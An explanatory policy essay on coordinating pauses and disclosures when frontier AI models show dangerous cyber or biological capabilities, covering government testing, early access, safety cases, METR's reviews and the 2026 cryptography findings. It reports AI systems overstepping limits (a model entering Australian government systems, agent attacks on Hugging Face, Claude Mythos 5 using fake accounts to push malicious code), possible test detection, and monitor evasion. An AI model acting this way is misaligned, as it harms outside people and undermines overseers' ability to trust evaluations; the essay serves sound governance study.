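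Testing lets government evaluators see for themselves what the model does, instead of relying on a written report. O'Brien and colleagues point out that they can also use classified knowledge about weapons that no company has. The American institute isn't a regulator, which may make companies more willing to show it bad results. But an institute that tests models doesn't run power grids or order vaccines, so it still has to pass the finding to someone who does. In 2024, O'Brien and colleagues thought it was unclear what the British and American institutes could lawfully tell even each other.

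Tests shortly before release also come too late to prevent harm that arises while a company trains a model or uses it internally, as in the Hugging Face break-in. Early access has been hard to arrange, too. O'Brien and colleagues quote Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, who called testing before deployment "a nice idea but very difficult to implement".

A developer can also brief an agency, though nothing obliges it to. Anthropic and OpenAI did so before they announced cryptographic weaknesses in December 2026. The Frontier Model Forum describes such briefings as a normal part of information sharing, and says it is exploring what it might share with governments through its own channel.

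An executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June 2026 added some structure for cyber capabilities. According to the law firm Pillsbury, the order gave the Treasury 30 days to set up an "AI cybersecurity clearinghouse" with the help of other agencies. The clearinghouse confirms flaws in software, decides which are most urgent and coordinates the patches. Despite its name, it does a different job from the body that O'Brien and colleagues proposed, since a developer could send it the flaws a new model had found without reporting how capable the model was.

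The order deals with capability separately. It told officials to develop classified tests of models' cyber capabilities, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models count as "covered frontier models". Officials also had until 1 August to design a voluntary arrangement for those models. Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* (2026) lists its main terms: a developer may ask whether its model is covered, give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it, and work with officials to choose those partners.

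The clearinghouse and the tests cover much of what O'Brien and colleagues wanted for cyber, and 30 days is enough time to repeat an evaluation and warn the operators most at risk. But developers can choose not to take part, and the order rules out using this arrangement to create a compulsory licence. The choice of the NSA is also debatable. It has some of the government's best cyber experts, but it breaks into foreign networks as well as protecting American ones, so it has a reason to keep a new way of attacking software secret for a while. The US government has long had a process for deciding which of the software flaws it finds to disclose and which to keep secret, and a developer that reports a capability may reasonably want to know whether the government will treat that capability the same way.

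### Early access to Mythos

Anthropic gave defenders a head start before the order existed. In April 2026 it withheld Mythos from the public but offered it to selected organisations for defensive work, under the name Project Glasswing. The named partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorgan Chase, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation. Anthropic also gave access to about 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It chose all the organisations itself, mainly based on how much other people depend on their software.

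Anthropic reported that Mythos had already found thousands of serious flaws, including a 27-year-old one in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. It said more than 99% of them were still unpatched when it announced the project. Finding flaws had become much quicker than fixing them, and a maintainer with two volunteers doesn't gain much from a list of 300 problems. This is the best argument for the June order's clearinghouse, which is supposed to decide what to patch first.

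One objection to the arrangement is that a private company decided whom to protect. Nearly all the named partners were large American companies, and some were Anthropic's investors, suppliers or customers. A water utility in Ohio or a health ministry in Kenya was unlikely to be included, though it may run older and weaker systems than Microsoft does. Anthropic also had an interest in pleasing important customers, whether or not this influenced its choice.

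The choice is defensible, partly because the benefits spread beyond the partners. If the Linux Foundation helps to fix a flaw in Linux, everyone who installs the update is safer, including utilities and ministries. Starting with the makers of widely used software probably protects more people per patch than any other order would. Speed also mattered, and a public process for choosing partners might have outlasted the head start. Each additional partner would also have been another place from which the model could leak.

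None of this helps organisations, including many utilities and hospitals, that use equipment no large partner maintains or never install updates. The June order does address them, according to the House Republican Policy Committee (2026), which mentions rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities among those that should get better access to security tools, though this is still much less than access to the model.

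The order also gives the government a part in choosing trusted partners, but Mondaq's *White House issues executive order on AI and cybersecurity* notes that it contains no selection criteria. Developers previously made this choice alone, and involving the government is an improvement only if the government is fairer. O'Brien and colleagues ask that a clearinghouse be impartial, with funding and staff that no single party controls. Applying the same standard to early access would mean publishing the criteria in advance, such as how many people depend on a system and how quickly its owner can patch it, and letting organisations that were left out apply. Foreign defenders would still have a weak claim to access under an American scheme, even though many of them run the same software.

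### Why biology has no equivalent

The June order's clearinghouse and tests cover only cyber, and Anthropic's early access served people who defend computers. For several reasons, defenders against biological threats don't have better channels than cyber defenders, even though biology is where developers first strengthened their safeguards as a precaution.

In cybersecurity, software makers, security researchers and government agencies have spent decades agreeing on how to report flaws, and an AI company with a new finding can follow those practices. Biology has no such practice for reporting a general method of causing harm. The possible recipients in the United States include the health department, public health laboratories, vaccine makers and companies that synthesise DNA, which have little in common beyond facing the same threat.

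Defenders in biology can also do much less with an early warning. A software maker can write a patch in days and send it to millions of machines overnight, but a vaccine takes months or years to develop, test and distribute. Examples from O'Brien and colleagues reflect this difference. In the cyber example, defenders are largely safe after a year. In the biological one, which starts with an improved open-source tool for designing organisms, governments track the field and "gradually develop countermeasures".

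Giving defenders the model also helps them less in biology than in cybersecurity. Finding a flaw in a program takes the same skill as fixing it, but knowing how to make a virus more dangerous doesn't by itself provide a treatment. Some advances in biological design may help with vaccines, and defenders should have early access to those. For the rest, giving more people access mostly increases the number who could misuse the model or let it leak. Warnings about biology are also harder to write. Naming the pathogen and the step that the model made easier may give an attacker most of what they need, but without those details a laboratory may not know what to prepare for.

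DNA synthesis companies are the most promising place to start. They are few enough to contact, and someone who wants to build a pathogen from a computer design will often need to order DNA. Many of the companies screen orders by comparing them with the sequences of known dangerous organisms. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the companies work with researchers on screening that doesn't rely on similarity alone, because a model that can design new sequences could evade similarity checks. A developer could then warn the companies, through a trusted intermediary, that models can now disguise a certain class of sequence, and the companies could tighten their checks before the developer releases its model. The intermediary would need funding and biologists with security clearances.

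### The hotline between Washington and Beijing

*Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities*, the summary the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy published with the full proposal, limits the proposal to American companies, law and government. A clearinghouse in Washington has no authority over a developer in Hangzhou, and Chinese hospitals need warning as much as American ones do.

After President Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026, the two governments agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and to hold regular talks on the technology's risks and benefits. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes their statements, which nearly match, except that the White House uses "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred term, where the Chinese text uses "AI". On 10 November the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, described the channel as a direct way for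 either government to quickly warn the other of a serious incident involving its models. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that public statements still didn't specify who would staff the channel, what counted as an incident or what either side should do after an alert.

Such a channel could be very useful for accidents. In June 2026, during internal training and evaluation, one of OpenAI's models entered non-public parts of an Australian government service for Medicare statistics. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. Australia is an American ally, but if the model had entered a Chinese ministry's systems instead, officials in Beijing would have seen an intrusion from American servers and had good reason to suspect American intelligence. A quick, believable explanation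 might prevent retaliation.

Earlier hotlines between the United States and China have a poor record of being answered. According to logogram's *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, American calls went unanswered in 1999, after the bombing of China's embassy in Belgrade, and in 2001, after two aircraft collided near Hainan. A call over the telephone link between the two defence ministries requires 48 hours' notice, and an AI agent could do nearly all of its harm in that time. OpenAI, by comparison, gives its own staff 30 minutes to rule out an alarm about a model.

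Regular contact would probably help more than better equipment, because officials who already know one another are more likely to pick up the phone and to believe what they hear. In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren model their proposal on the two countries' consultations on military encounters at sea. They argue that such talks survive when the meetings are regular, the subject is narrow and both sides get something practical out of them.

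Even a hotline that worked perfectly might not carry news of a dangerous capability. Both governments promised a channel for incidents, and finding a capability in an evaluation isn't an incident. Either government might also withhold the news, because a warning would reveal how far its companies have got and could look like a threat. Nor can a government share what it doesn't know, and the American government will learn of a capability only if a company chooses to report it or government testers find it.

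## Investigating the capability and deciding when to resume

While governments and defenders prepare, the companies that have stopped work need to find out what would make it safe to start again. Alaga and Schuett suggest that a third party, such as an auditor or regulator, should oversee the investigation. They doubt that rivals could help, because of confidentiality and competition law.

### Finding out why the model failed

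A failed evaluation shows that a model has a dangerous ability, but not where the ability came from. It might come from certain documents in the training data, from training on programming tasks, or from the model's greater size. If the source is a few thousand virology papers, the developer can leave them out next time, but if it is size, any model that large might have the ability too.

Developers save copies of a model during training, and can test them to find out when the ability appeared and what the model was learning at the time, which often gives a good clue to the cause. Explaining the ability from the model's inner workings is harder. In 2023, Alaga and Schuett thought such interpretability research took too long to be practical during a pause. It has since become useful for monitoring, as with the detectors OpenAI runs on Astra's internal activity, but detecting an attack doesn't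 explain how the model learned to attack.

Anthropic blamed the break-ins by its models on poor operational security as well as on the models' biased reasoning and recklessness. The cause matters because a company can fix a network setting in an afternoon, while faults in a model require changes to training, and it takes much longer to find out whether the changes have worked.

Outside investigators can check the developer's account only if they get the records. MINT Research's *Agent Risks and Oversight* (2026) describes how researchers from Redwood Research and METR studied OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face, which involved about 700 AI agents. The researchers had about 1,300 very long transcripts, and made some of their major findings only after OpenAI supplied more complete data. They used agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had played a part in the attack, to help read the material.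 Those agents repeatedly left out evidence, made errors and were too confident. Nobody can read that much text during a short pause, so investigators will have to use AI and check samples of its work.

### Removing the capability or guarding it

Training a model to refuse harmful requests leaves the underlying ability in place, and a thief with the weights could train the refusals away.

A developer can remove the ability by training a new model without the relevant data, but this means repeating the training run. It can also try to remove the knowledge from the existing model, which is known as unlearning, but this may only hide it. Evaluators can check by giving the model a little more training on the subject. If the skill returns quickly, the knowledge was still there, but if it doesn't, another attempt might still recover it.

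Developers can more realistically remove specialised knowledge such as virology, which most customers would never miss, than cyber capabilities, which depend on programming skills that developers want to keep. They will mostly have to guard cyber capabilities against misuse instead.

Developers can test a safeguard by paying outsiders to attack it. A successful attack proves that the safeguard has a weakness, but a run of failed attacks is much weaker evidence that it is secure. Suppose testers make 300 independent attempts to get past a filter and all of them fail. A filter that lets through 1% of attempts would still block all 300 about 5% of the time, so the testers can't confidently rule out a rate of 1%. At that rate, attackers who tried 10,000 times would succeed about 100 times. Real attackers also learn from their failures, so they are more dangerous than this calculation suggests.

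Testers may also be attacking a safeguard that isn't running everywhere. *Anthropic Risk Report* (Constantin, 2026) recounts that from May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's biological and chemical weapons filters did not run on its human feedback platforms, where contractors talk to models and rate their answers. About 50,000 people had access and produced around 133 million exchanges. The setting that switched off the filters also switched off the logging, so nobody noticed. When Anthropic later had a model search the exchanges, it flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, and all but 62 came from the company's own teams or from deliberate attempts to test the models. The damage may have been small, but for eleven months a tester who found the public product's filter excellent could have wrongly concluded that it protected the company's models everywhere. Before work resumes, someone should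 check that each safeguard is switched on wherever people use the model.

### Testing again

The developer then repeats the evaluation and hopes for a better result, but a better result can be hard to interpret. In the summer of 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking puzzle on a simulated network. AISI had turned off the model's cyber safeguards and deliberately left internet access on. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs the model went beyond the test in ways that affected real people and organisations. In one case it used fake accounts to pressure a real software developer to approve malicious code.

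Newer models behaved better in later tests. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether the improvement came from better training or from the models detecting that they were being tested. Better training would mean the fix has worked, but if the models were detecting the tests, they may behave as badly as before when they don't detect one. The score would improve in either case, so a scheme that relied on it alone would have let the developer resume.

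This problem affects capability tests less, but the tests may be too easy. Before Mythos 5 was released, METR (2026) gave it 38 of METR's hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on the model's abilities. METR concluded that the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, but had to rely partly on past trends and on what Anthropic told it.

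### Why the safety threshold should be higher

Alaga and Schuett describe the safety threshold, which sets the conditions for resuming, as the counterpart to the danger threshold, but they suggest making it harder to satisfy. The model might have to pass a more demanding and more varied set of evaluations than the one it failed.

Suppose an evaluation has 100 tasks, and a developer must stop if its model solves 60 or more. The developer retests the model every month. Until April it makes only small adjustments, which don't work. Before the May test it retrains the model without some of the data that taught it the skill.

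| Test | Tasks solved | Resume below 60 | Resume at 45 or below |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 63 | Stop | Stop |
| February | 58 | Resume | Stay stopped |
| March | 61 | Stop again | Stay stopped |
| April | 57 | Resume | Stay stopped |
| May | 44 | Continue | Resume |
| June | 49 | Continue | Continue |

The model was equally dangerous from January to April. If it can solve 60% of tasks of this kind, chance alone will put its score at 60 or more about half the time. If the developer uses the same threshold for stopping and resuming, it restarts twice with a model it hasn't fixed. With a stricter threshold for resuming, an unchanged model would score low enough to resume less than 1% of the time. The June score of 49 doesn't stop work again, because only the danger threshold applies once work has resumed.

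Under the stricter rule, every company in the pause would lose the extra months for nothing if the model had been harmless all along. The rule also gives developers more reason to avoid failing the evaluation. GovAI reports that Anthropic said it rewrote its policy partly because crossing a threshold had become so burdensome that the company had an incentive not to declare that it had crossed one. A long pause that is hard to end would strengthen that incentive, so it only makes sense if someone other than the developer decides whether a model has crossed the danger threshold.

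The tests should be varied because the developer has spent the pause working on the one its model failed. That work may have removed the skill, or only the model's ability to do the 100 tasks in that test.

A test score can't show when to resume if the developer adds safeguards instead of removing the capability. Because safeguards are off during the test, the model would still score 63 however good its filters were, and a pause that depended on the score would never end. The developer has to show instead that the model is acceptably safe with particular safeguards, users and security.

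### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the remaining risk from a system is acceptable in a given setting. Operators of nuclear plants and offshore oil rigs have written them for decades. The author states an overall claim, breaks it into smaller claims, gives the evidence for each and says what could prove it wrong. A reader who disagrees can then point to the step they think fails.

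*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), an early assessment of this kind for a frontier model, concluded that the risk of the company's models acting on their own in ways that contributed substantially to a later catastrophe was "very low, but not fully negligible". Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) makes a longer argument about the same danger, based on eight main claims. These include that its models are unlikely to be hiding strong abilities, that severe misalignment across all of a model's behaviour is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe from misalignment that appears only in certain situations. The report also lists ways the argument could be wrong, including that the models recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes and that their abilities might change suddenly as they grow.

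How much a safety case relies on each claim depends on what the model can do. Anthropic's policy allows an early case to rely heavily on the limits of the model's capabilities if the danger is still only plausible. As the danger becomes harder to rule out, the company expects the case to need other evidence, such as restrictions on the model's access, monitoring, and tests of whether the model tends to deceive people. Once AI systems do much of the research behind a safety case, Anthropic wants reviewers to consider that the systems may have manipulated the evidence. This may happen soon, since the August report already includes Claude's review of its argument.

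### METR's review of October 2026

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes checked this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and describe their review as "relatively lightweight". Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it, but made no redactions, and METR kept all its conclusions. METR's earlier *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) also drew on other internal material, written answers from the company and interviews with staff.

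Their best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models was low as of July 2026. They based this more on the models' limited capabilities than on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose. In March, METR (2026) had raised a related problem with a report on Claude Opus 4.6, arguing that the model's awareness of being tested might weaken the evidence that it was well aligned.

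If the argument for safety relies mainly on a model's lack of capability, a more capable successor can undermine it. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a model can sabotage its developer's work unnoticed, a 10% chance that such a model would try, and a 50% chance that the safeguards would then fail. The overall risk is 0.05% (0.01 × 0.1 × 0.5). If the chance that the next model has this capability is 50%, the risk becomes 2.5%, fifty times as high, with the same training and safeguards. In practice it would probably rise further, because a model that is better at sabotage is likely to be better at evading monitors too.

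A coordinated pause starts when a model has failed a capability test. The developer can then no longer argue that the model isn't capable enough to be dangerous, which was the argument METR found most convincing. It has to rely on safeguards and alignment, where METR found the evidence weaker. So a developer with an acceptable safety case today could still be unable to write one that would justify ending a pause.

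This is less discouraging for misuse than for misalignment, the subject of METR's review. Outsiders can test a biology filter by attacking it, but nobody has an equally direct way to find out what a model would do if it stopped expecting a test. A fuller review might also have found better evidence for the safeguards, although the unpublished examples suggested the opposite.

METR got much more access for a November assessment of how far AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk had been low in July, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold by then. Anthropic had said in August that they had not, though with less confidence than before, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns*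 (2026).

The public can't easily judge who was right. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. Much of that evidence was also open to several interpretations. A rival whose pause depended on a judgement like this would have to trust the auditor's conclusion.

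### Who lifts the pause

Alaga and Schuett consider leaving the decision to each developer, to the developers together, to an auditor or to a regulator.

| Who decides | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Each developer | Knows its own model and can act quickly | Profits from deciding early |
| Developers together | Each knows when the others will restart | Votes may follow commercial interest, and competition law may forbid the arrangement |
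| Auditor | Has access to the models and can apply one standard to all | Holds great power over its clients, and may be unable to publish its reasons |
| Regulator | Can demand evidence and enforce the decision | May be slow, short of specialists or under political pressure |

If each developer decides for itself when to resume, Alaga and Schuett expect the others to want to resume before the developer whose model failed the evaluation, because they have lost as much time and feel less responsible for the problem. The developer that reported the capability would then restart last and be worse off for having reported it.

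Voting has a different problem. Suppose five developers take part and three are so far behind that none of their models counts as similar. Those three lose nothing while the pause lasts, and they have the votes to prolong it until they catch up.

An auditor seems best placed to judge the evidence, and a regulator to enforce that judgement. Anthropic says in its policy that third parties should ideally decide whether each relevant developer's safety arguments are adequate. For now, Anthropic mostly decides this for its own models, which GovAI compares to "grading its own homework".

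Whoever decides should let each company resume once it shows that its own models meet the safety threshold. A common restart date would make a company that fixed its model in three weeks wait for one that took six months, and would remove much of the reason to hurry.

### Time limits and appeals

A pause without a deadline could last for years because nobody is willing to approve ending it. But if the pause expires automatically on a set date, a developer can investigate slowly and wait for it to end.

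The two-stage trigger deals with most of this, because a hold becomes a shared pause only once a second test confirms the danger. The hold could lapse after 30 days without confirmation, which would have been barely long enough in Astra's case. A confirmed pause would last until the developer met the safety threshold, but the auditor would have to decide, and give reasons, within a fixed time of receiving the safety case. That time can't be very short, since METR published its October review 67 days after Anthropic's report came out and 97 days after the date the report's findings applied to.

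Permission to resume could also expire. In a June progress report, METR (2026) found that regular assessments of a company's overall risk looked more promising than a single check before each release. A developer might therefore get permission for three months, with an earlier review if it trained a substantially stronger model or someone broke its safeguards.

A developer that thinks the auditor has made a mistake needs a way to appeal. For a pausing agreement, Alaga and Schuett propose an independent arbitrator, such as a panel of experts, to settle disputes. The panel could hear claims that a test was faulty, that a model wasn't similar enough to be included in the pause, or that the auditor had ignored new evidence. Work should stay paused during the appeal because restarting early could cause harm that the panel can't undo.

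Outsiders should also be able to challenge a decision to resume, since no developer in the pause has much reason to. But a body with that right may not use it. Mowshowitz points out in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can request an outside review of the company's risk report, but had not done so for the August edition.

### Capability jumps after a pause

Critics of pausing worry that the first model trained after a pause may be so much stronger than the last one that nobody is prepared for it. While training is stopped, researchers keep finding better algorithms and companies keep buying chips, and developers can use all of this at once when training resumes.

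The size of the jump depends on the length of the pause. Suppose chips and algorithms together improve ninefold a year, as in Anthropic's example of normal progress, and a developer trains a new model every six months. The jump between models is then normally threefold. After a two-month pause it would be about 4.3-fold, and after a six-month pause it would be ninefold. Anthropic's original policy allowed for a sixfold increase between tests, and the jump would exceed that after a pause of just under four months. If progress were twice as fast and the developer trained models twice as often, a two-month pause would be enough to exceed the sixfold allowance.

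A pause doesn't make the eventual model stronger than it would otherwise have been, but developers lose the intermediate model, which might have given them a warning. They can recover most of that benefit by restarting in stages, first training and testing a model three times larger in this sense, and only then training one nine times larger. This takes extra weeks, and every developer would be tempted to skip the middle step, so whoever lifts the pause should approve individual training runs rather than training in general. With that condition, the objection counts heavily against long pauses on all training but only slightly against a pause of a month or two over one capability.

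### When safety research raises capability

The other objection is that the safety work developers do during a pause will also make their models more capable. Training on human feedback makes a model less likely to do harm, but also makes it follow instructions better. Evaluators who find new ways to bring out a model's hidden abilities have also found ways to make it more useful. Even a risk assessment can contain valuable technical information, which is why Anthropic redacted so much of METR's.

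The overlap depends on the kind of work. Protecting the weights, screening users and filtering requests do very little to make the underlying model smarter, but retraining can make it much smarter. A scheme could let developers do the first three freely but require the auditor's approval for each training run, a limit on the run's computing power, and a test of the model's general abilities before and after. If a run meant to make the model safer also made it much better at mathematics, the developer would have to keep the new version inside the company until the auditor had assessed it.

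A pause would still allow some capability gains, because making a model safer often makes it more useful, and nobody can fully separate the two. But developers also do this research when nothing is paused, alongside a great deal of work aimed purely at capability, and even an imperfect pause would stop most of that capability work.

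## A worked case: the cryptographic weaknesses found in 2026

While testing unreleased models in 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects online payments and private messages. They reported the weaknesses to the US government, and the public heard about them in the first week of December. Unlike the summer's break-ins, this case began with testing, so it is a fairer comparison with the procedure that Alaga and Schuett propose.

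### What a weakness could mean

Two computers that have never shared a secret can set up a private connection because some calculations are easy to do and extremely hard to undo. RSA, a widely used method, relies on the difficulty of splitting a huge number into its prime factors. Elliptic-curve methods rely on a different calculation that is also hard to undo. A mathematical weakness is a way to undo such a calculation faster than experts thought possible.

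The danger of a faster attack depends heavily on how much faster it is. The best publicly known attack on a common 256-bit elliptic curve takes about 2¹²⁸ steps. A network of computers doing a billion billion steps a second would need about 11 trillion years to finish it. If a new method cut the work to 2¹⁰⁰ steps, cryptographers might well call the curve broken, but the same network would still need 40,000 years. At 2⁸⁰ steps, it would need two weeks.

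The public doesn't know where the new findings fall on this scale. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, notes that neither the companies nor the government has said which standards the findings affect, or whether they break those standards or only weaken the assumptions behind them.

### How the news came out

The companies are also keeping their discovery dates secret. The earliest clue comes from a Reuters story that The Jerusalem Post ran as *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*. Unnamed sources told Reuters that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had paused AI-powered cryptography research at the NSA's request. One source said Anthropic's pause began in October. If that is right, the NSA was worried enough to intervene at least 32 days before it warned defenders.

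Two pieces of news on 30 November started the public confusion. The Information's *OpenAI Tells Researchers to Steer Clear of Cryptography-Breaking Math* reported that OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, had told staff to stop using the company's AI on problems whose solution might break cryptography. Anthropic also published a theoretical attack on two post-quantum standards, newer methods designed to withstand quantum computers. ABC News' *'Do not ignore this'* (2026) reported that independent cryptographers called the computation this attack needs "galactic". The attack is unrelated to the secret findings, but people mixed the two up for days.

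On 2 December the government issued two notices that gave quite different impressions. In its own notice, the NSA told owners of national security systems, which handle classified information, to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography. It said AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some systems in use, and that these, alongside quantum computing, presented "a significant threat". In the other notice, the NSA, CISA and the White House's cyber office described the same disclosures but found no "immediate and widespread threat". The agencies consulted the companies in making that assessment.

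The notices don't strictly contradict each other. A spy agency can record encrypted messages today and read them once an attack becomes practical. If that takes ten years, a military plan that must stay secret for 20 is already at risk, while most of today's card payments will no longer matter by then. The owner of a classified network therefore has reason to hurry even if bank accounts are safe. But neither notice explained how it fitted with the other, and someone who read only the NSA's could reasonably have feared the worst.

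Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which the NSA had briefed, was more direct. Its chief technical officer, Ollie Whitehouse, told the Financial Times that the discovery was new and valid, concerned algorithms in current use and posed no immediate threat (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*). In the quoted remarks, Whitehouse didn't say whether British experts had checked the mathematics themselves.

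The companies confirmed their part on 5 December in a joint statement, published by Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI. They said the weaknesses lay in the underlying mathematics, had always existed and did not affect the post-quantum standards set by NIST, the US standards institute. They did not publish their methods.

*The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that by then bitcoin and other cryptocurrencies had plunged and cybersecurity stocks had soared. It also quotes an unnamed US official as saying that people "don't need to hoard food". The fall in bitcoin made some sense, since its owners prove their ownership with elliptic-curve signatures, but prices are poor evidence of how serious the weaknesses are because most traders were presumably guessing.

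The joint statement describes "close consultation" with the government on what to disclose and when, but doesn't identify who made the final decisions. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, suggested on a podcast that the government did, saying it had correctly claimed the decision about "who sees what when" for itself. Journalists also had some influence on the timing, since the Financial Times linked the companies' findings to the NSA's warning two days before the companies did.

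### What the agencies asked defenders to do

The NSA's notice gave organisations a list of tasks that didn't depend on knowing the secret. They should:

- find out where they use cryptography, including in signatures and in the checks that devices run on their own built-in software;
- deal early with hardware that may be impossible to update after purchase;
- require the new standards when they buy equipment, and plan how to upgrade or replace what they already have;
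- make sure systems can switch algorithms quickly, which the agency calls "cryptographic agility";
- keep track of systems that still use the old methods, and report them where the rules require it.

Matishak and Martin (2026) reported in *Feds* that operators received more detailed guidance to find and remove several unapproved methods, including some that websites commonly use.

Much of this work was already planned. *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings* (Sabin, 2026) reports that NIST had been releasing post-quantum standards since 2024 and that Google had moved its recommended deadline for adopting them to 2029. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) notes that the NSA's own programme already had a deadline of 1 January 2027. President Trump had signed a separate order in June to speed up the switch. Anthropic and OpenAI moved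 their own migration deadlines from several years away to the first half of 2027, with earlier deadlines for critical systems.

### Comparison with the procedure

| Step | On the record | From unnamed sources | Not public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | Both companies found weaknesses while testing unreleased models | | The tests, the severity, and whether a model crossed a danger threshold |
| Containment | Limited access to the findings, tighter security around the most capable models, and more safeguards on commercial and internal ones | Three companies paused cryptography research | Whether anyone paused training or held back a model because of the findings |
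| Notice to rivals | None before the public warnings | | Whether either company privately warned the other, or anyone else |
| Notice to government | Both companies reported "promptly" | | The dates, and how much they handed over |
| Response | Public warnings, and faster migration at both companies | Google was among the three that paused | Whether other developers tested their own models |
| Resumption | None | The NSA proposed rules for future research | Who would decide, and on what conditions |

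The evaluation supports one of Alaga and Schuett's main assumptions, that rivals with similar models are likely to develop similar capabilities. Two companies separately reached the same kind of result within months of each other, so if one developer had kept such a finding to itself, another might soon have made a similar one. The support would be stronger if the companies had said whether they found the same weaknesses.

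It is less clear that either model failed an evaluation in the sense the scheme requires. Anthropic's policy has no cyber threshold. OpenAI had already rated its Astra model Critical for cyber in September, but hasn't said whether Astra was the model involved. The companies may have recognised that the results were alarming without applying any rule.

The joint statement shows that the companies had agreed on a text by 5 December, after the government had gone public. It doesn't show that either company warned the other when it made its discovery. It also doesn't mention the Frontier Model Forum's channel, which both could have used.

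The statement also does not announce a pause in training or release. Anthropic's 30 November delay to new releases, meant to allow time for better misuse filters, might be related, since both companies now say they are strengthening safeguards against code-breaking. However, nothing published connects the delay to the statement.

If the pause in cryptography research happened as Reuters describes, it is the closest thing so far to coordinated pausing, with a government agency relaying the request between rivals. Google reportedly stopped the same kind of work as the two companies that had found weaknesses, even though it isn't publicly known to have found any itself.

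The facts are disputed, however. According to Barrett (2026), in *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*, the NSA pushed back on 8 December against reports that it had asked for a pause. The agency could say it wasn't slowing AI and still have asked three companies to drop one line of research. Several news organisations reported pauses, and Altman's remarks are consistent with the government having stepped in. Some kind of pause seems likely, but its terms and the NSA's exact role are uncertain.

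Even on the fullest account, the companies stopped much less than Alaga and Schuett propose. They could still train models with the general mathematical ability that probably led to the discoveries. If they also stopped testing models' code-breaking ability, it would grow while fewer people measured it. Faisal (2026), in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*, writes that the New York Times reported that the NSA wanted a small team at each company to handle any further work in coordination with the agency. Such teams could continue some testing, but outsiders would learn little from it.

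Resumption is the least developed step. Reuters' sources said the NSA was considering security clearances for researchers, a first look at significant findings and limits on what commercial users could do. Those rules would determine who may do the work and who hears about it first, but they set no safety threshold. Nobody appears to have proposed the obvious one, which is to let researchers resume or publish once a set share of critical systems has moved to the new standards.

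### The argument over secrecy

Secrecy about the method is easy to defend because organisations need years to replace their cryptography, and a published attack would help criminals and foreign governments long before most defenders had finished. Even naming the affected algorithm might help a rival laboratory, which could set thousands of AI agents to work on that algorithm instead of searching at random.

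The objection is that two companies and one government decided what the rest of the world could know about cryptography everyone relies on. Soghoian (2026) writes in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* that the people who know the details are, as he understands it, sworn to secrecy, and that outside cryptographers have largely stayed silent. NIST, which sets the civilian standards, posted one short statement on 3 December that named no algorithms and didn't seem to address the secret findings.

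Outsiders speculated about what had been withheld, and Soghoian collects their comments. Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, said his company had received a briefing and advised people to assume that both RSA and elliptic curves were affected. Rob Joyce, formerly of the NSA, thought people were reading too much into the warnings. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely used cryptography library, inferred from the algorithms flagged in the NSA's guidance that the secret might be an attack on 256-bit elliptic curves that needs no quantum computer. If he is right, withholding the name of the affected algorithm did little to stop a capable attacker from working it out, but still left hospitals and small banks unsure which algorithm was affected.

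Vagueness causes practical problems. Soghoian worries that panic will lead to rushed upgrades that take important systems down. An organisation that can replace only a tenth of its systems next year needs to know which tenth to choose. The agencies could fairly reply that everyone should eventually abandon all the older methods, whichever one is weak. That makes the objection less serious, because defenders at least know what they have to replace, but it doesn't help them decide where to start.

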